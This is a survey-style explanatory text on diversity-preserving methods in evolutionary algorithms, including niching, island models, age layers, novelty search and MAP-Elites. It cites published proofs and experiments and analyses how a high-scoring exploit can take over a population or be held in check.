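TwoMax is a toy problem on which mathematicians can prove whether such methods work. A candidate is a string of n zeros and ones, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The all-ones and all-zeros strings both score n, and they differ in every position. Reaching either string is easy, so the test is whether one population can find both.

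*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys proofs that start from the same simple algorithm. The algorithm keeps m candidates, picks a parent at random and flips each bit of a copy with probability 1/n. The copy replaces one of the worst candidates if it scores at least as well. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) extends the comparison. In the table, "efficiently" means in time that grows no faster than m × n × log n.

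| Method | Condition | Chance of finding both peaks efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | m much smaller than n/log n | Approaches 0 as n grows |
| No duplicate genomes | m much smaller than √n | Approaches 0 |
| No duplicate scores | m at most polynomial in n | Approaches 0 |
| Deterministic crowding | m at most polynomial in n | At least 1 − 2^(1−m) |
| Fitness sharing, radius n/2 | m at least 3 | 1 |
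| Clearing, radius n/2, one winner per niche | m at least n²/4, at most polynomial in n | 1 |
| Restricted tournaments, small samples | m much smaller than n^(1/w) | Approaches 0 |
| Restricted tournaments, large samples | w at least 2.5 m ln n | At least 1 − 2^(3−m′), where m′ is the smaller of m and log n |
| Probabilistic crowding | Any m | Exponentially small |

Without protection, one branch dies out because the search reaches the other branch's peak first. Suppose it reaches the all-zeros string first. Whenever the algorithm picks that string as a parent and flips no bits, the population gains another copy, which replaces a lower-scoring candidate. Copies usually fill the population before any candidate reaches the other peak. After that, a mutation would have to flip all n bits at once to reach it, which for 30 bits has a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10^44.

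Forbidding duplicate genomes still lets near-copies fill a small population. The all-zeros string has n neighbours that differ from it by a single bit, and they all score n − 1.

A ban on duplicate scores lets the branch that reaches its peak first displace the other, even though the rule seems stricter. Under this ban, an offspring must replace any candidate with the same score. Most mutations of a nearly perfect string make it slightly worse, so the first branch easily produces offspring with lower scores, and these replace candidates on the other branch. Candidates on the other branch can avoid this only by reaching higher scores, which requires much rarer mutations.

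Deterministic crowding prevents this kind of replacement. Its m lineages evolve independently, and each is equally likely to end at either peak. The probability that they all end at the same peak is 2^(1−m), so a search with ten lineages has about a 0.998 probability of finding both.

Fitness sharing can send a candidate down a hill. Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation*, measured distance as the difference in the number of ones. Suppose a population has three 100-bit strings, two at the all-ones peak and a third with 80 ones. If the third produces an offspring with 79 ones, the algorithm removes the parent, because its shared score is 80/3.18, or 25.157, while the offspring's is 79/3.14, or 25.159. Repeated steps like this lead the third candidate down past 50 ones and then up the other hill.

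A population of two is too small, because the search ends with both candidates at the same peak more than half the time. Producing many offspring at once is also risky, because sharing then lowers a crowded group's scores so much that selection can remove the whole group. In experiments by Oliveto and colleagues, the search almost always failed when it produced at least as many offspring per generation as it had parents.

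Clearing works because it gives all the losers in a niche the same score of zero. They can then drift away from the peak without penalty until one gets beyond the radius and starts a new niche. This needs a large population, since the winner keeps producing offspring near the peak. For 100-bit strings, the sufficient size in the table is 2,500. *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) also proved that populations much smaller than about n fail, because the winner's descendants repeatedly replace all the losers before any of them gets far enough.

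If the sample in a restricted tournament includes no candidate from the offspring's own branch, the offspring competes with the other branch and may remove one of its last members. This is unlikely with the large samples that the theorem requires. For 100 candidates and 100 bits, the sample is about 1,150 draws with replacement, which will almost certainly include the whole population.

Probabilistic crowding fails to climb either hill. In *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018), Covantes Osuna and Sudholt prove that its choice between parent and child is almost the same as a coin toss. In a string with 80 ones out of 100, four out of five single-bit mutations lower the score, and a near-random choice hardly corrects for this. The lineage therefore drifts back toward about 50 ones, as in a random string. More candidates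 don't help, since each lineage has the same problem.

### When one peak is an exploit

These theorems don't cover exploits, because TwoMax's two peaks are equally high and both count as success. Sudholt notes that the proof for sharing depends on the exact scores, while the results for clearing extend to hills with different slopes. Analyzing an exploit requires working through the mechanisms again with unequal scores.

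Deterministic crowding stops a pole from spreading by copying, because its offspring can replace only their own parent. But each lineage can still mutate into a pole, and it then stays one because a jumper cannot replace a higher-scoring parent. Suppose that one offspring in 10,000 mutates this way, and that each of 100 lineages produces one offspring per generation. The first pole appears after about 100 generations. In a well-mixed population with pairwise tournaments, the jumpers would probably be gone about nine generations later. With deterministic crowding, about 37 of the 100 lineages are still jumpers after 10,000 generations. After 50,000, each lineage has about a 1 in 150 chance of still being a jumper.

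In this example, deterministic crowding extends the jumpers' survival from roughly a hundred generations to tens of thousands, but the reported result is still a pole from about generation 100 onward. Crossing poles with jumpers would also weaken the protection, because a child that inherits the exploit might resemble its jumper parent more than its pole parent and replace the jumper.

Restricted tournaments let a pole spread at first and then almost stop it. Suppose each offspring competes with the most similar of ten random members, and similarity reliably separates poles from jumpers. A pole's offspring can then replace a jumper only if all ten are jumpers. With exact copying and 100 offspring per generation, a single pole grows to about 25 poles in ten generations. But at 50 poles, they replace only about one jumper every 20 generations, and at 70 poles, about one every 2,400. Jumpers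 never regain places, because their offspring lose to any pole they meet, but some can remain for a very long run. The size of the exploit's lead doesn't change this.

Clearing can also protect a jumper with a score of 2.6 from a pole with a score of ten billion. If each is the best in its niche, both keep their scores, and the algorithm removes cleared candidates before either of them. This works in the version that Covantes Osuna and Sudholt analyse, where the algorithm picks parents at random and uses scores only to decide which candidates to replace. If it picked parents in proportion to their scores, it would almost always pick the pole, and the jumper would survive only if the algorithm copied each niche's winner into the next generation.

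The jumper can still lose its place in two ways. Its score becomes zero if it is within the clearing radius of a pole. And if there are more niches than places, the algorithm removes the lowest-scoring winners, so enough different poles can push the jumper out.

Probabilistic crowding protects jumpers least against the highest-scoring exploits, where they need it most. A pole that scores 70 replaces a jumper parent 74% of the time, and one that scores ten billion almost always does. The method also favors a jumper that scores 26 only slightly over one that scores 25, so jumpers hardly improve.

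### Islands and migration

An island model divides the population into smaller ones, called islands, that evolve separately. Every τ generations (the migration interval), each island sends copies of some members to its neighbours, where they compete with the residents. The islands may form a ring or a grid, or every island may be a neighbour of every other. Several systems that evolve programs with language models use islands.

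Once a pole appears on any island, migration will carry it to every connected island. If each island sends its best member every τ generations, the pole leaves at the next migration, after τ/2 generations on average, and then crosses one more link at each migration. It reaches an island D links away after about (D − 1/2)τ generations.

If 100 candidates are split evenly among ten islands in a two-way ring, with a migration every 50 generations, the pole takes about 225 generations to reach the farthest island, five links away. It takes about 425 on a one-way ring and only about 25 if all the islands are neighbours. Pairwise tournaments then need about five more generations to fill the last island's ten places. These figures assume that every migrant establishes itself.

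Migration can also happen at random times. *General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) treats a probability p of migration in each generation as similar to a fixed interval of 1/p. With p = 1/50, the pole again needs about 225 generations on average to reach every island of the two-way ring. The number of poles rises in steps, because they fill one island quickly and then spread no further until the next migration. *Centric selection* (2011) describes a model of this pattern that sums one S-shaped growth curve per island. A designer who saw the number level off could mistake a pause between migrations for the end of the takeover.

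The number of migrants matters less than the interval. If a single migrant pole has a four in five chance of establishing itself, as in the earlier tournament example, the average delay per link rises from τ to 1.25τ. With three migrants, the chance that all of them fail is below 1%, and the delay is almost exactly τ. Sending random members instead of the best ones changes little when the interval is long, because the poles will have filled the sending island by then.

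Very long migration intervals bring diminishing returns because each island can find the exploit by itself. If one offspring in 10,000 is a pole, an island of ten individuals produces its first pole after about 1,000 generations on average. Even with no migration, the average island would lose its jumpers soon after. A jumper lineage lasts ten times as long under deterministic crowding, because a new pole replaces only one lineage rather than a whole island.

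But migration can also help. Sudholt describes a problem that Lässig and Sudholt designed to require it. The search must fill several blocks of a string with ones, in order. At the start of each block, a run of zeros earns as much as a run of ones, but the reward for zeros soon stops increasing, so a lineage that has collected zeros gets stuck. A single large population eventually collects zeros in some block and gets stuck as a whole, and so do islands without migration. With suitable migration, islands that collected ones pull ahead and send copies of their solutions to the others, and the search succeeds in polynomial time.

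When an exploit has the highest score, the same process replaces the jumpers on the islands with poles. The islands offer less protection as migration becomes more frequent. *Analysis of Speedups in Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (2011) describes the extreme case, in which every island holds one candidate and sends it to all the others in every generation. The model then behaves like a search that keeps only the best candidate.

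### Protecting young lineages

A new design often scores badly because it has had no time to improve. Age-based methods protect it for a while from competition with older designs, so a creature with half a spring leg may survive long enough to develop the rest.

In *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) evolved the bodies and controllers of soft robots together. If a mutation lengthens a robot's legs, its old controller may no longer move them properly, even though the new body could be faster with a suitable controller. The team therefore tracked each robot's body age, the number of generations since its body last changed. A robot could lose its place only to a better robot whose body was no older, which gave new bodies time to acquire suitable controllers.

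Over 30 trials of 5,000 generations, the best robots travelled an average of 31.95 voxels (the small cubes that make up their bodies) with this protection and 21.72 without it. The unprotected runs made no significant progress after generation 1,000. Cheney and colleagues also counted how often a new body started out worse than its parent and later surpassed it. This happened 76.7 times per run with protection and 1.4 times without.

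To test whether protection helped simply by keeping the population more varied, the team protected new controllers instead of new bodies. Those robots travelled 22.05 voxels, which was not significantly better than no protection. The gain therefore came from protecting new bodies while the rest of the design adapted to them.

The same rule gives little protection against an exploit. A newly mutated pole has a body age of zero and a score of 70, so it can immediately displace any jumper whose body is at least as old. It can't displace jumpers with newer bodies, but its offspring may also have new bodies and so could displace them.

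The age-layered population structure (*ALPS*; Hornby, 2006) divides a population into layers by age. A random new candidate has age zero, and an offspring is one generation older than its oldest parent, so age measures how long genetic material has been evolving rather than how long one candidate has existed. Each layer except the last has an age limit. Parents come from the same layer or the next younger one, and a candidate that exceeds its layer's limit moves up only if it scores better than the worst member of the next layer. At regular intervals, the algorithm refills the youngest layer with random candidates.

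Hornby compared the layered method with others on designing an antenna similar to one his team had evolved for a NASA mission. Over 20 trials of ten million evaluations each, the layered method averaged a penalty score of 28.7 (lower is better), against 153.1 for an ordinary search and 97.1 for deterministic crowding. Restarting the ordinary search 100 times within the same budget gave 47.6. The layered and ordinary searches had performed about equally well after 100,000 evaluations, so the advantage appeared only in longer runs.

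Age layers let young jumpers evolve even when old poles fill the upper layers, because parents never come from an older layer. But once jumpers reach the age limit of their layer, they have to compete with the poles, so a jumper that needs 500 generations of refinement may not survive that long. Poles can also evolve in a young layer. Hornby observed that the best candidate's offspring usually take over its layer. With his tournaments of seven, selection alone would fill a layer of 100 with copies of the best candidate in about three generations.

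Hornby also tested a method that separates layers by score instead of age. It averaged 148.0 on the antenna task, not significantly better than the ordinary search. A mediocre candidate can stay in a low layer indefinitely, which Hornby considers a flaw because it blocks newcomers. This could help when the population contains an exploit. If the score boundary fell between poles and jumpers, the poles would move to the top layer and the jumpers could persist below them, although the search would still report a pole.

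## Novelty search

Niching methods limit which candidates compete with each other, but they still use the score to pick the winners. Novelty search leaves the score out of selection. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) breed from the candidates whose behaviour is least like anything seen before, and use the task only to check whether a candidate has solved it.

Novelty search is meant to deal with deceptive local optima. Designers rarely know in advance which clumsy creatures will lead to something good, so the method lets any creature that does something new reproduce.

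### Measuring novelty

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that say what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, these might be the coordinates of the place where it stops. After testing a candidate x, the computer finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. It then averages their distances from x:

novelty of x = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

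Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. Novelty replaces the score, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when it is tested. Without an archive, the population could abandon a behaviour and later earn a reward for returning to it.

Because the distance compares behaviours, somersaulting poles that all fall in the same way count as near-copies, however much their genomes differ.

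### Why a crowded exploit stops spreading

Suppose the descriptor for the jumping contest is how far from its starting point a creature comes to rest. Jumpers land 10 to 14 cm away, while poles topple and end up about 100 cm away. To keep the arithmetic short, k is 3 and the population has only six or seven members. The table gives the novelty of three members.

| Population and archive | Pole at 100 cm, score 70 | Jumper at 12 cm, score 25 | Stumbler at 50 cm, score 4 |
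|---|---|---|---|
| Five jumpers, one pole | 87 | 1.3 | None present |
| One jumper, five poles | 1.3 | 87 | None present |
| One jumper, five poles, one stumbler; archive of three earlier jumpers | 1.3 | 0.7 | 38 |

The first pole is 86, 87 and 88 cm from its nearest neighbours, so it has the most offspring. Its offspring also topple, and once there are five poles, the one at 100 cm is only 1, 1 and 2 cm from its nearest neighbours. The last jumper is now far more novel than any pole. Novelty doesn't depend on the scores, so the result would be the same even if the pole scored ten billion.

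With k = 15, a pole's advantage shrinks with every copy. If all the poles come to rest at one spot, a distance D from everything else, a pole with j copies beside it has a novelty of D × (15 − j)/15. Its novelty is about half of D with eight poles and zero with sixteen. In a tournament based on score, the fiftieth pole beats a jumper as easily as the first did. Fitness sharing also penalises crowding, but a high enough score outweighs the penalty.

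However, novelty search gives the jumpers no special protection. In the last row, the archive already contains jumpers at 11, 12 and 13 cm, so another adds nothing new, and the stumbler leaves the most offspring. Novelty search stops the pole from taking over by moving the population away from every behaviour it has already covered, including jumping, the intended one. A jumper may therefore survive only in the archive or in a separate record of promising candidates.

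### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley first compared novelty search with ordinary selection on a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. A neural network controlled the robot's turning and speed using readings from six rangefinders and from four sensors that gave the rough direction of the goal. Ordinary selection scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search used the finishing position as the descriptor. A third version selected parents at random.

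All three versions used NEAT with a population of 250 and the same settings, for up to 250,000 evaluations. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the hard maze a robot had to pass through places that scored much worse before it could reach the goal.

| Maze | Selection | Runs that reached the goal | Mean evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Score | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
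| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Score | 3 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting by score worked no better than selecting at random. A later passage in the paper gives four successes for the score-based search instead of three. Lehman and Stanley point out that NEAT already includes fitness sharing, so that kind of niching had not been enough to get the robots out of the dead ends. They also limited the archive to 250 entries, with each new entry overwriting the oldest. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, about as quickly as before.

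Their second experiment used a two-legged robot in a three-dimensional physics simulation. The robot had six joint movements and only two sensors, which registered whether each foot was touching the ground. It had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could, and a fall ended the test. The ordinary search scored it by the squared distance it covered. The descriptor for novelty search was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second.

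In 50 runs of each method, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for the score-based search. The best single gait covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the score-based search. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs, whereas more than 40% of the score-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. Falling in a new way earns a reward only until the search has found most ways of falling. After that, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

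Both experiments test deceptive dead ends, and neither contains an exploit that scores above the intended solution. In the maze, a robot at the goal has the highest possible score. In the walking experiment, a good walk carried the robot farther than a fall, because its body was fixed and it could not grow taller to fall farther, as Sims's creatures could. Lehman and Stanley could therefore rely on the score to recognise a success once the search had produced one.

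### Selecting for novelty and score together

Ignoring the score wastes information when the score is partly right, so several researchers have combined the score with a reward for unusual behaviour. In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, Mouret and Doncieux (2012) compared the main methods on three robot tasks with two kinds of genome. Rewarding behavioural diversity substantially improved the search whatever the task or genome. The most efficient methods were multi-objective, which treat score and diversity as separate goals. They rank one candidate above another only if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one.

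This rule can let a jumper survive alongside an exploit. In the second row of the table of novelty values, the pole has the higher score but the jumper is more novel, so neither beats the other, however large the pole's lead. If the search added the two numbers instead, a score of ten billion would make a novelty of 87 irrelevant. But whether the jumper survives depends on what the search compares it with. In the last row, where the archive contains earlier jumpers, the pole is ahead on both goals.

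*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) applied novelty search to much larger neural networks. It started from an evolution strategy, which keeps one network, tests many slightly altered copies of it, and shifts its connection strengths toward those of the copies that did best. In the paper's versions, five networks share an archive of past behaviours, and the algorithm updates the more novel networks more often.

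One version selects for novelty alone. A second ranks the altered copies by score and by novelty and gives both ranks equal weight, so even an enormous score counts for no more than first place. A third starts with all the weight on the score, moves it gradually toward novelty when progress stalls, and moves it back when scores rise again.

The team tested these versions on a simulated humanoid that earned reward for the distance it travelled in one direction. A small three-sided enclosure stood in its path. With the ordinary evolution strategy, the humanoid got stuck in the enclosure in all ten runs. Novelty alone got the humanoid around it but made slow progress. The equal mix did significantly better than either (p < 0.01), and the adaptive version did significantly better than the equal mix, although its humanoid also walked into the enclosure at first.

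When there was no enclosure and the reward was for distance in any direction, the ordinary strategy beat both novelty alone and the equal mix, and the adaptive version roughly matched the ordinary strategy. The pattern was similar on 12 Atari games. The table gives median scores over five runs for four of those games.

| Game | Score only | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
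| Seaquest | 960 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| Q*bert | 1,075 | 1,234.1 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |

In Seaquest, the ordinary strategy produced a submarine that sank to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. Surfacing briefly sacrifices points but allows a much longer game. The adaptive version got stuck the same way because it changed its weights too slowly. It matched the equal mix when the team let it adjust them every 10 generations instead of every 50.

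Diversity helped in the five games where Conti and colleagues had seen the ordinary strategy get stuck. The equal mix had a higher median score than the ordinary strategy in all five. It had a lower median in six of the other seven games, and every version scored zero in the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge.

These are again tests of dead ends. Q*bert is the game in which the Freiburg player found a bug worth nearly a million points, but the medians here are too low to show how novelty would affect that exploit. The adaptive version could make an exploit worse, because if taller poles keep raising the best score, the algorithm registers steady progress and does not shift weight toward novelty.

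### Where novelty search fails

Novelty search works best when there are few easy ways to be different. To test this, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could leave it and travel into empty space. A robot could then count as novel just by leaving in a slightly different direction. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for the score-based search.

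Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion on a task with a much larger space of solutions, where selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting on the score. They proposed using novelty to sustain diversity within a score-based search instead.

Novelty search can avoid this problem even with a long descriptor. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during each test, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as with a shorter one. They suggest that NEAT helped by starting with small networks, so that simple behaviours came before chaotic ones. The maze's walls also kept robots from earning novelty by simply driving away.

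The descriptor also doesn't have to be precise. In another test, Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even with the worst grid, which had only 16 squares, novelty search reached the goal after 117,107 evaluations on average. It did much worse with the score as the descriptor, succeeding in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance from the goal then counted as identical even if they were in opposite parts of the maze, so a robot in a dead end could keep a promising one elsewhere from counting as new.

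Exploits can also make a descriptor a bad choice. If a fault in the maze simulator let some robots pass through walls, a descriptor that recorded only the finishing position would give the same value to a robot that cheated its way to the goal and one that drove there properly. If the search found the cheating robot first, the other would earn little novelty for reaching the goal. Recording the route would distinguish the two, but a designer who didn't suspect the fault might see no need to record it.

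A descriptor can also separate exploits from each other. In the jumping example, a longer pole comes to rest farther away, so poles of 100, 150 and 200 cm count as different behaviours. Novelty search could then fill much of the population with poles, although no single length would take over.

Faults in a simulator can attract the search directly, because they often let a candidate do something that no working candidate can. In the walking experiment, the descriptor squares the distance travelled, and the distance measure squares the differences again. If a fault threw one robot 100 metres and another robot walked 4 metres, the thrown robot's final position would count as about 390,000 times as far as the walker's from a robot that fell on the spot. NEAT would give the thrown robot's species nearly all the offspring. If the fault always threw robots to the same place, crowding would soon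 end the advantage. A fault that scattered them widely could stay rewarding for much longer, like the empty space outside the open maze.

Novelty search also does little to improve a good solution. A jumper that scores 30 gets no more credit than one that scores 25 if both land in the same place. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this and suggest using an ordinary score to refine the most promising results. They also report that Mouret repeated the maze experiment and found that novelty alone reached the goal fastest, while novelty combined with score produced robots that finished closer to the goal's exact location. Another remedy, novelty search with local competition, compares scores only among candidates that behave alike.

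### Minimal criteria, learned descriptors and surprise

Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search to keep the search away from useless novelty. In this method, a candidate must meet some basic condition before its novelty counts. They took the idea from nature, where organisms can live in many ways as long as they reproduce. In the open maze, the designer could require robots to finish inside the original walls. If almost no early candidates meet the condition, though, the search has little to breed from.

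A designer who knows about an exploit can exclude it with such a rule. A limit on how far a creature may turn over would exclude the somersaulting poles, though not a tall tower that scores well by standing still. A minimum score is much less useful, because the exploit passes it easily. Gomes (2013) tested a version on robot swarms that makes the criterion stricter during the run. If the criterion were a minimum score in the jumping contest, raising it above 25 would exclude the jumpers and leave the poles, which score 70.

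With learned descriptors, the designer wouldn't have to choose the numbers by hand. For their Atari experiments, Conti and colleagues described each game by the contents of the console's memory, 128 numbers at every step. They suggested that a network could learn a shorter description from the screen images, for example by compressing them, but left this for future work. A compressed description might well keep the features that vary most and lose a small detail that separates a jump from a fall. Mouret and Doncieux found that a general-purpose distance, which counts mismatches between two records of behaviour, worked at least as well as distances designed for each task. That is encouraging for designers who don't know what to measure, but the result is about success at the task, not whether the distance would separate an exploit from the intended solution.

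*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) describes a search that rewards candidates for differing from what recent trends predict. If the typical creature came to rest at 40 cm two generations ago and at 50 cm in the last one, a simple prediction for the current generation is 60 cm. A creature that stops at 40 cm is then surprising, even though earlier creatures stopped there too. The search can therefore return to behaviours that novelty search would count as already explored, perhaps including that of a jumper the population left behind.

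Surprise search did at least as well as novelty search on four hand-designed mazes and 60 generated ones, and was faster on average. *Coupling Novelty and Surprise for Evolutionary Divergence* proposes rewarding both, since a behaviour can be new but predictable, or familiar but unexpected. Neither reward uses the score, so an exploit's high score gives it no advantage during the search, but the designer can't use either reward to identify which of the resulting candidates does the job.

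### Picking the intended solution

Someone still has to choose a candidate at the end of a run, and sorting the archive by score puts the poles at the top. Conti and colleagues' program makes this choice automatically, returning the network with the highest average reward found during training, even in the version that selects only for novelty. Their archive stores descriptors but not the networks that produced them. A designer who later found that the returned network was an exploit could see from the archive that other behaviours had occurred, but would have to evolve them again.

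A person can select the candidates instead. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, showed users a screen of candidate robots from the same kind of maze. Users selected the ones that looked promising, then chose whether to breed from them directly, run a short novelty search from them, or improve them with an ordinary score. This method outperformed novelty search alone by a factor of three to four and was eight to ten times faster in wall-clock time, even with a person making the selections.

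A user watching the jumping contest would probably notice that the poles were falling over, and could select the jumpers as parents regardless of their scores. This is harder when the flaw isn't visible, as with Feldt's braking programs, which produced records of apparently gentle landings. Woolley and Stanley also cite a finding that people usually tire of selecting parents this way after 10 to 20 generations in one session.

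A large archive can make the choice harder. Suppose it contains 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are different kinds of pole and one is a jumper. A designer who inspects the 20 highest scorers will see only poles, and a designer who inspects 20 at random has a 2% chance of seeing the jumper. Grouping the candidates by behaviour and inspecting one from each group would work much better, if the descriptor puts the jumper and the poles in different groups.

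## Quality-diversity archives

Quality-diversity search does this grouping during the run. It looks for a collection of candidates that behave differently and are each the best of their kind, so it compares scores only between candidates that behave alike. A pole that scores ten billion can't displace a jumper, as long as the search treats poles and jumpers as different kinds.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe one of the simplest methods of this type, MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a score and a behaviour descriptor, then divides the range of each number in the descriptor into intervals. This produces a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of candidate, such as tall, light robots. The search then goes through these steps:

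1. Generate some random candidates, test them, and record each one's score and descriptor.
2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several belong in the same cell, keep only the highest scorer.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of the candidate in it.
4. Test the copy and find the cell that matches its descriptor, which may not be its parent's cell.
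5. If that cell is empty, or if the copy scores higher than the current holder, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 3.

The grid is both the archive and the population. Every filled cell has the same chance of supplying the next parent, so a high score doesn't make a candidate more likely to be selected. A new candidate competes only with the current occupant of its cell, if there is one, and replaces it only if it scores higher.

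At the end of a run, each cell contains the highest scorer that ever fell into it. An intended solution therefore survives unless an exploit in the same cell outscores it. Exploits in other cells can't remove it, no matter how many there are or how high they score.

Mouret and Clune tested the method on neural networks that had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The descriptor was a network's connection cost and how cleanly it divided into separate modules. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary search and filled them with better networks. Its best networks also outperformed those from the ordinary search, even though that search selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary.

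They think the ordinary search got stuck in dead ends. When they traced the ancestry of four networks in the grid, the lineages often passed through many distant cells, so a mediocre network of one kind could be the ancestor of an excellent one of another kind. A creature with half a spring leg would benefit in the same way, because it needs only a cell of its own to survive. But the retina task had no exploits, because the score was the percentage of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns, and nothing could outscore a network that did the task perfectly.

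### Two grids for the jumping contest

Suppose the descriptor for the jumping contest consists of a creature's height and how far it turns over during the test. If only a tall body falls hard enough to turn completely over, two cells stay empty.

| Body | Stays upright | Tips onto its side | Turns right over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Spring-legged jumper, 25 | Stumbler, 4 | Empty |
| Medium | Stiff-legged hopper, 10 | Toppler, 8 | Empty |
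| Tall | Swayer, 2 | Faller, 9 | Somersaulting pole, 70 |

The pole can earn its points only by behaving in an unusual way, so it occupies only one cell. The pole and the jumper each supply one parent in seven. A better pole can replace the current pole but not the jumper, which is in a different cell. This protection depends on the descriptor. If the designer had recorded only height, a tall jumper that scored 30 would have competed with the pole for the same cell and lost.

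Suppose instead that the simulator has a fault that gives a score of 90 to any creature with two overlapping blocks in its foot, whatever the creature does. Creatures of any height can have these blocks, and they can stand, tip or somersault with them.

| Body | Stays upright | Tips onto its side | Turns right over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Stands still, 90 | Tips over, 90 | Empty |
| Medium | Stands still, 90 | Tips over, 90 | Empty |
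| Tall | Stands still, 90 | Tips over, 90 | Somersaults, 90 |

This exploit takes over the grid one cell at a time. If a fraction q of a faulty creature's offspring keep the flaw and land in another of the N filled cells, each equally likely, the exploit needs on average 2(N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))/q offspring to take over all of them. With seven cells and q = 0.1, that is about 290. The grid then still contains three heights and three ways of moving, but no creature holds its cell because of its jumping. The short, upright cell might by luck hold a creature that still jumps, if a jumper's own offspring acquired the flaw first, but selection would no longer favour jumping.

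Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best candidates in different cells tend to have similar genomes, even when their behaviours vary widely. This similarity can let useful traits spread from cell to cell, which speeds up the search, but an exploit that works with any behaviour can spread in the same way.

### Novelty search with local competition

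MAP-Elites builds on novelty search with local competition, an earlier method by Lehman and Stanley that has no fixed cells. After testing a candidate, the earlier method finds its 15 nearest neighbours, by behaviour or body shape, in the current population and an archive. It then scores the candidate on its novelty and on how many of those neighbours it outperforms. Selection treats the two scores as separate goals instead of adding them together.

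A pole can earn at most 15 out of 15 for outscoring its nearest neighbours, whether it scores 70 or ten billion. A jumper that outscores 15 neighbouring jumpers earns the same. But if there are only five other jumpers and the next nearest neighbours are ten higher-scoring poles, the best jumper can outscore at most five of its 15 neighbours. A rare kind of candidate therefore gets less protection than it would in a grid, where a single candidate can hold a cell. Mouret and Clune make a similar point about the start of a run, when a candidate's nearest neighbours may be nothing like it.

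The method can succeed where an ordinary search fails. In *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018) tested it on 60 generated mazes. A search that scored robots by their distance from the goal failed in all 50 runs on every maze, while local competition succeeded in an average of 5.93 runs out of 50. However, the researchers had picked these mazes from more than 800 because the ordinary search always failed in them and local competition succeeded at least once, so the results don't show how often such mazes occur.

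### Archives for walking robots

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that set how the robot's joints swung. The descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground, rounded to one of five levels, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The score was the distance the robot covered in five simulated seconds. After 40 million simulated tests, which took about two weeks on one computer, the grid contained about 13,000 gaits.

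When the real robot slows down, it tries a gait with a high predicted speed in the archive and measures the actual speed. It then corrects its predictions for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for gaits with similar foot contact. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. The table compares the median speeds of the resulting gaits with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait.

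| Condition | Standard gait, metres per second | Gait from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With damaged or missing legs, the robot typically needed eight trials and just over a minute to find a working gait. Cully and colleagues also tried the same kind of trial and error directly on the 36 gait parameters, without the archive, and found no working gait.

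Damage to the robot made the archive's scores wrong, much as a flaw in the evaluation would. The fastest gaits in simulation no longer worked, but the archive had kept slower ones that did. Identifying them required a second, reliable measurement. The robot measured its speed with a camera, but when it flipped over, the software sometimes reported that it had moved several metres, which might have made a robot lying on its back seem the fastest of all. Cully and colleagues therefore counted every reading below zero or above two metres as zero.

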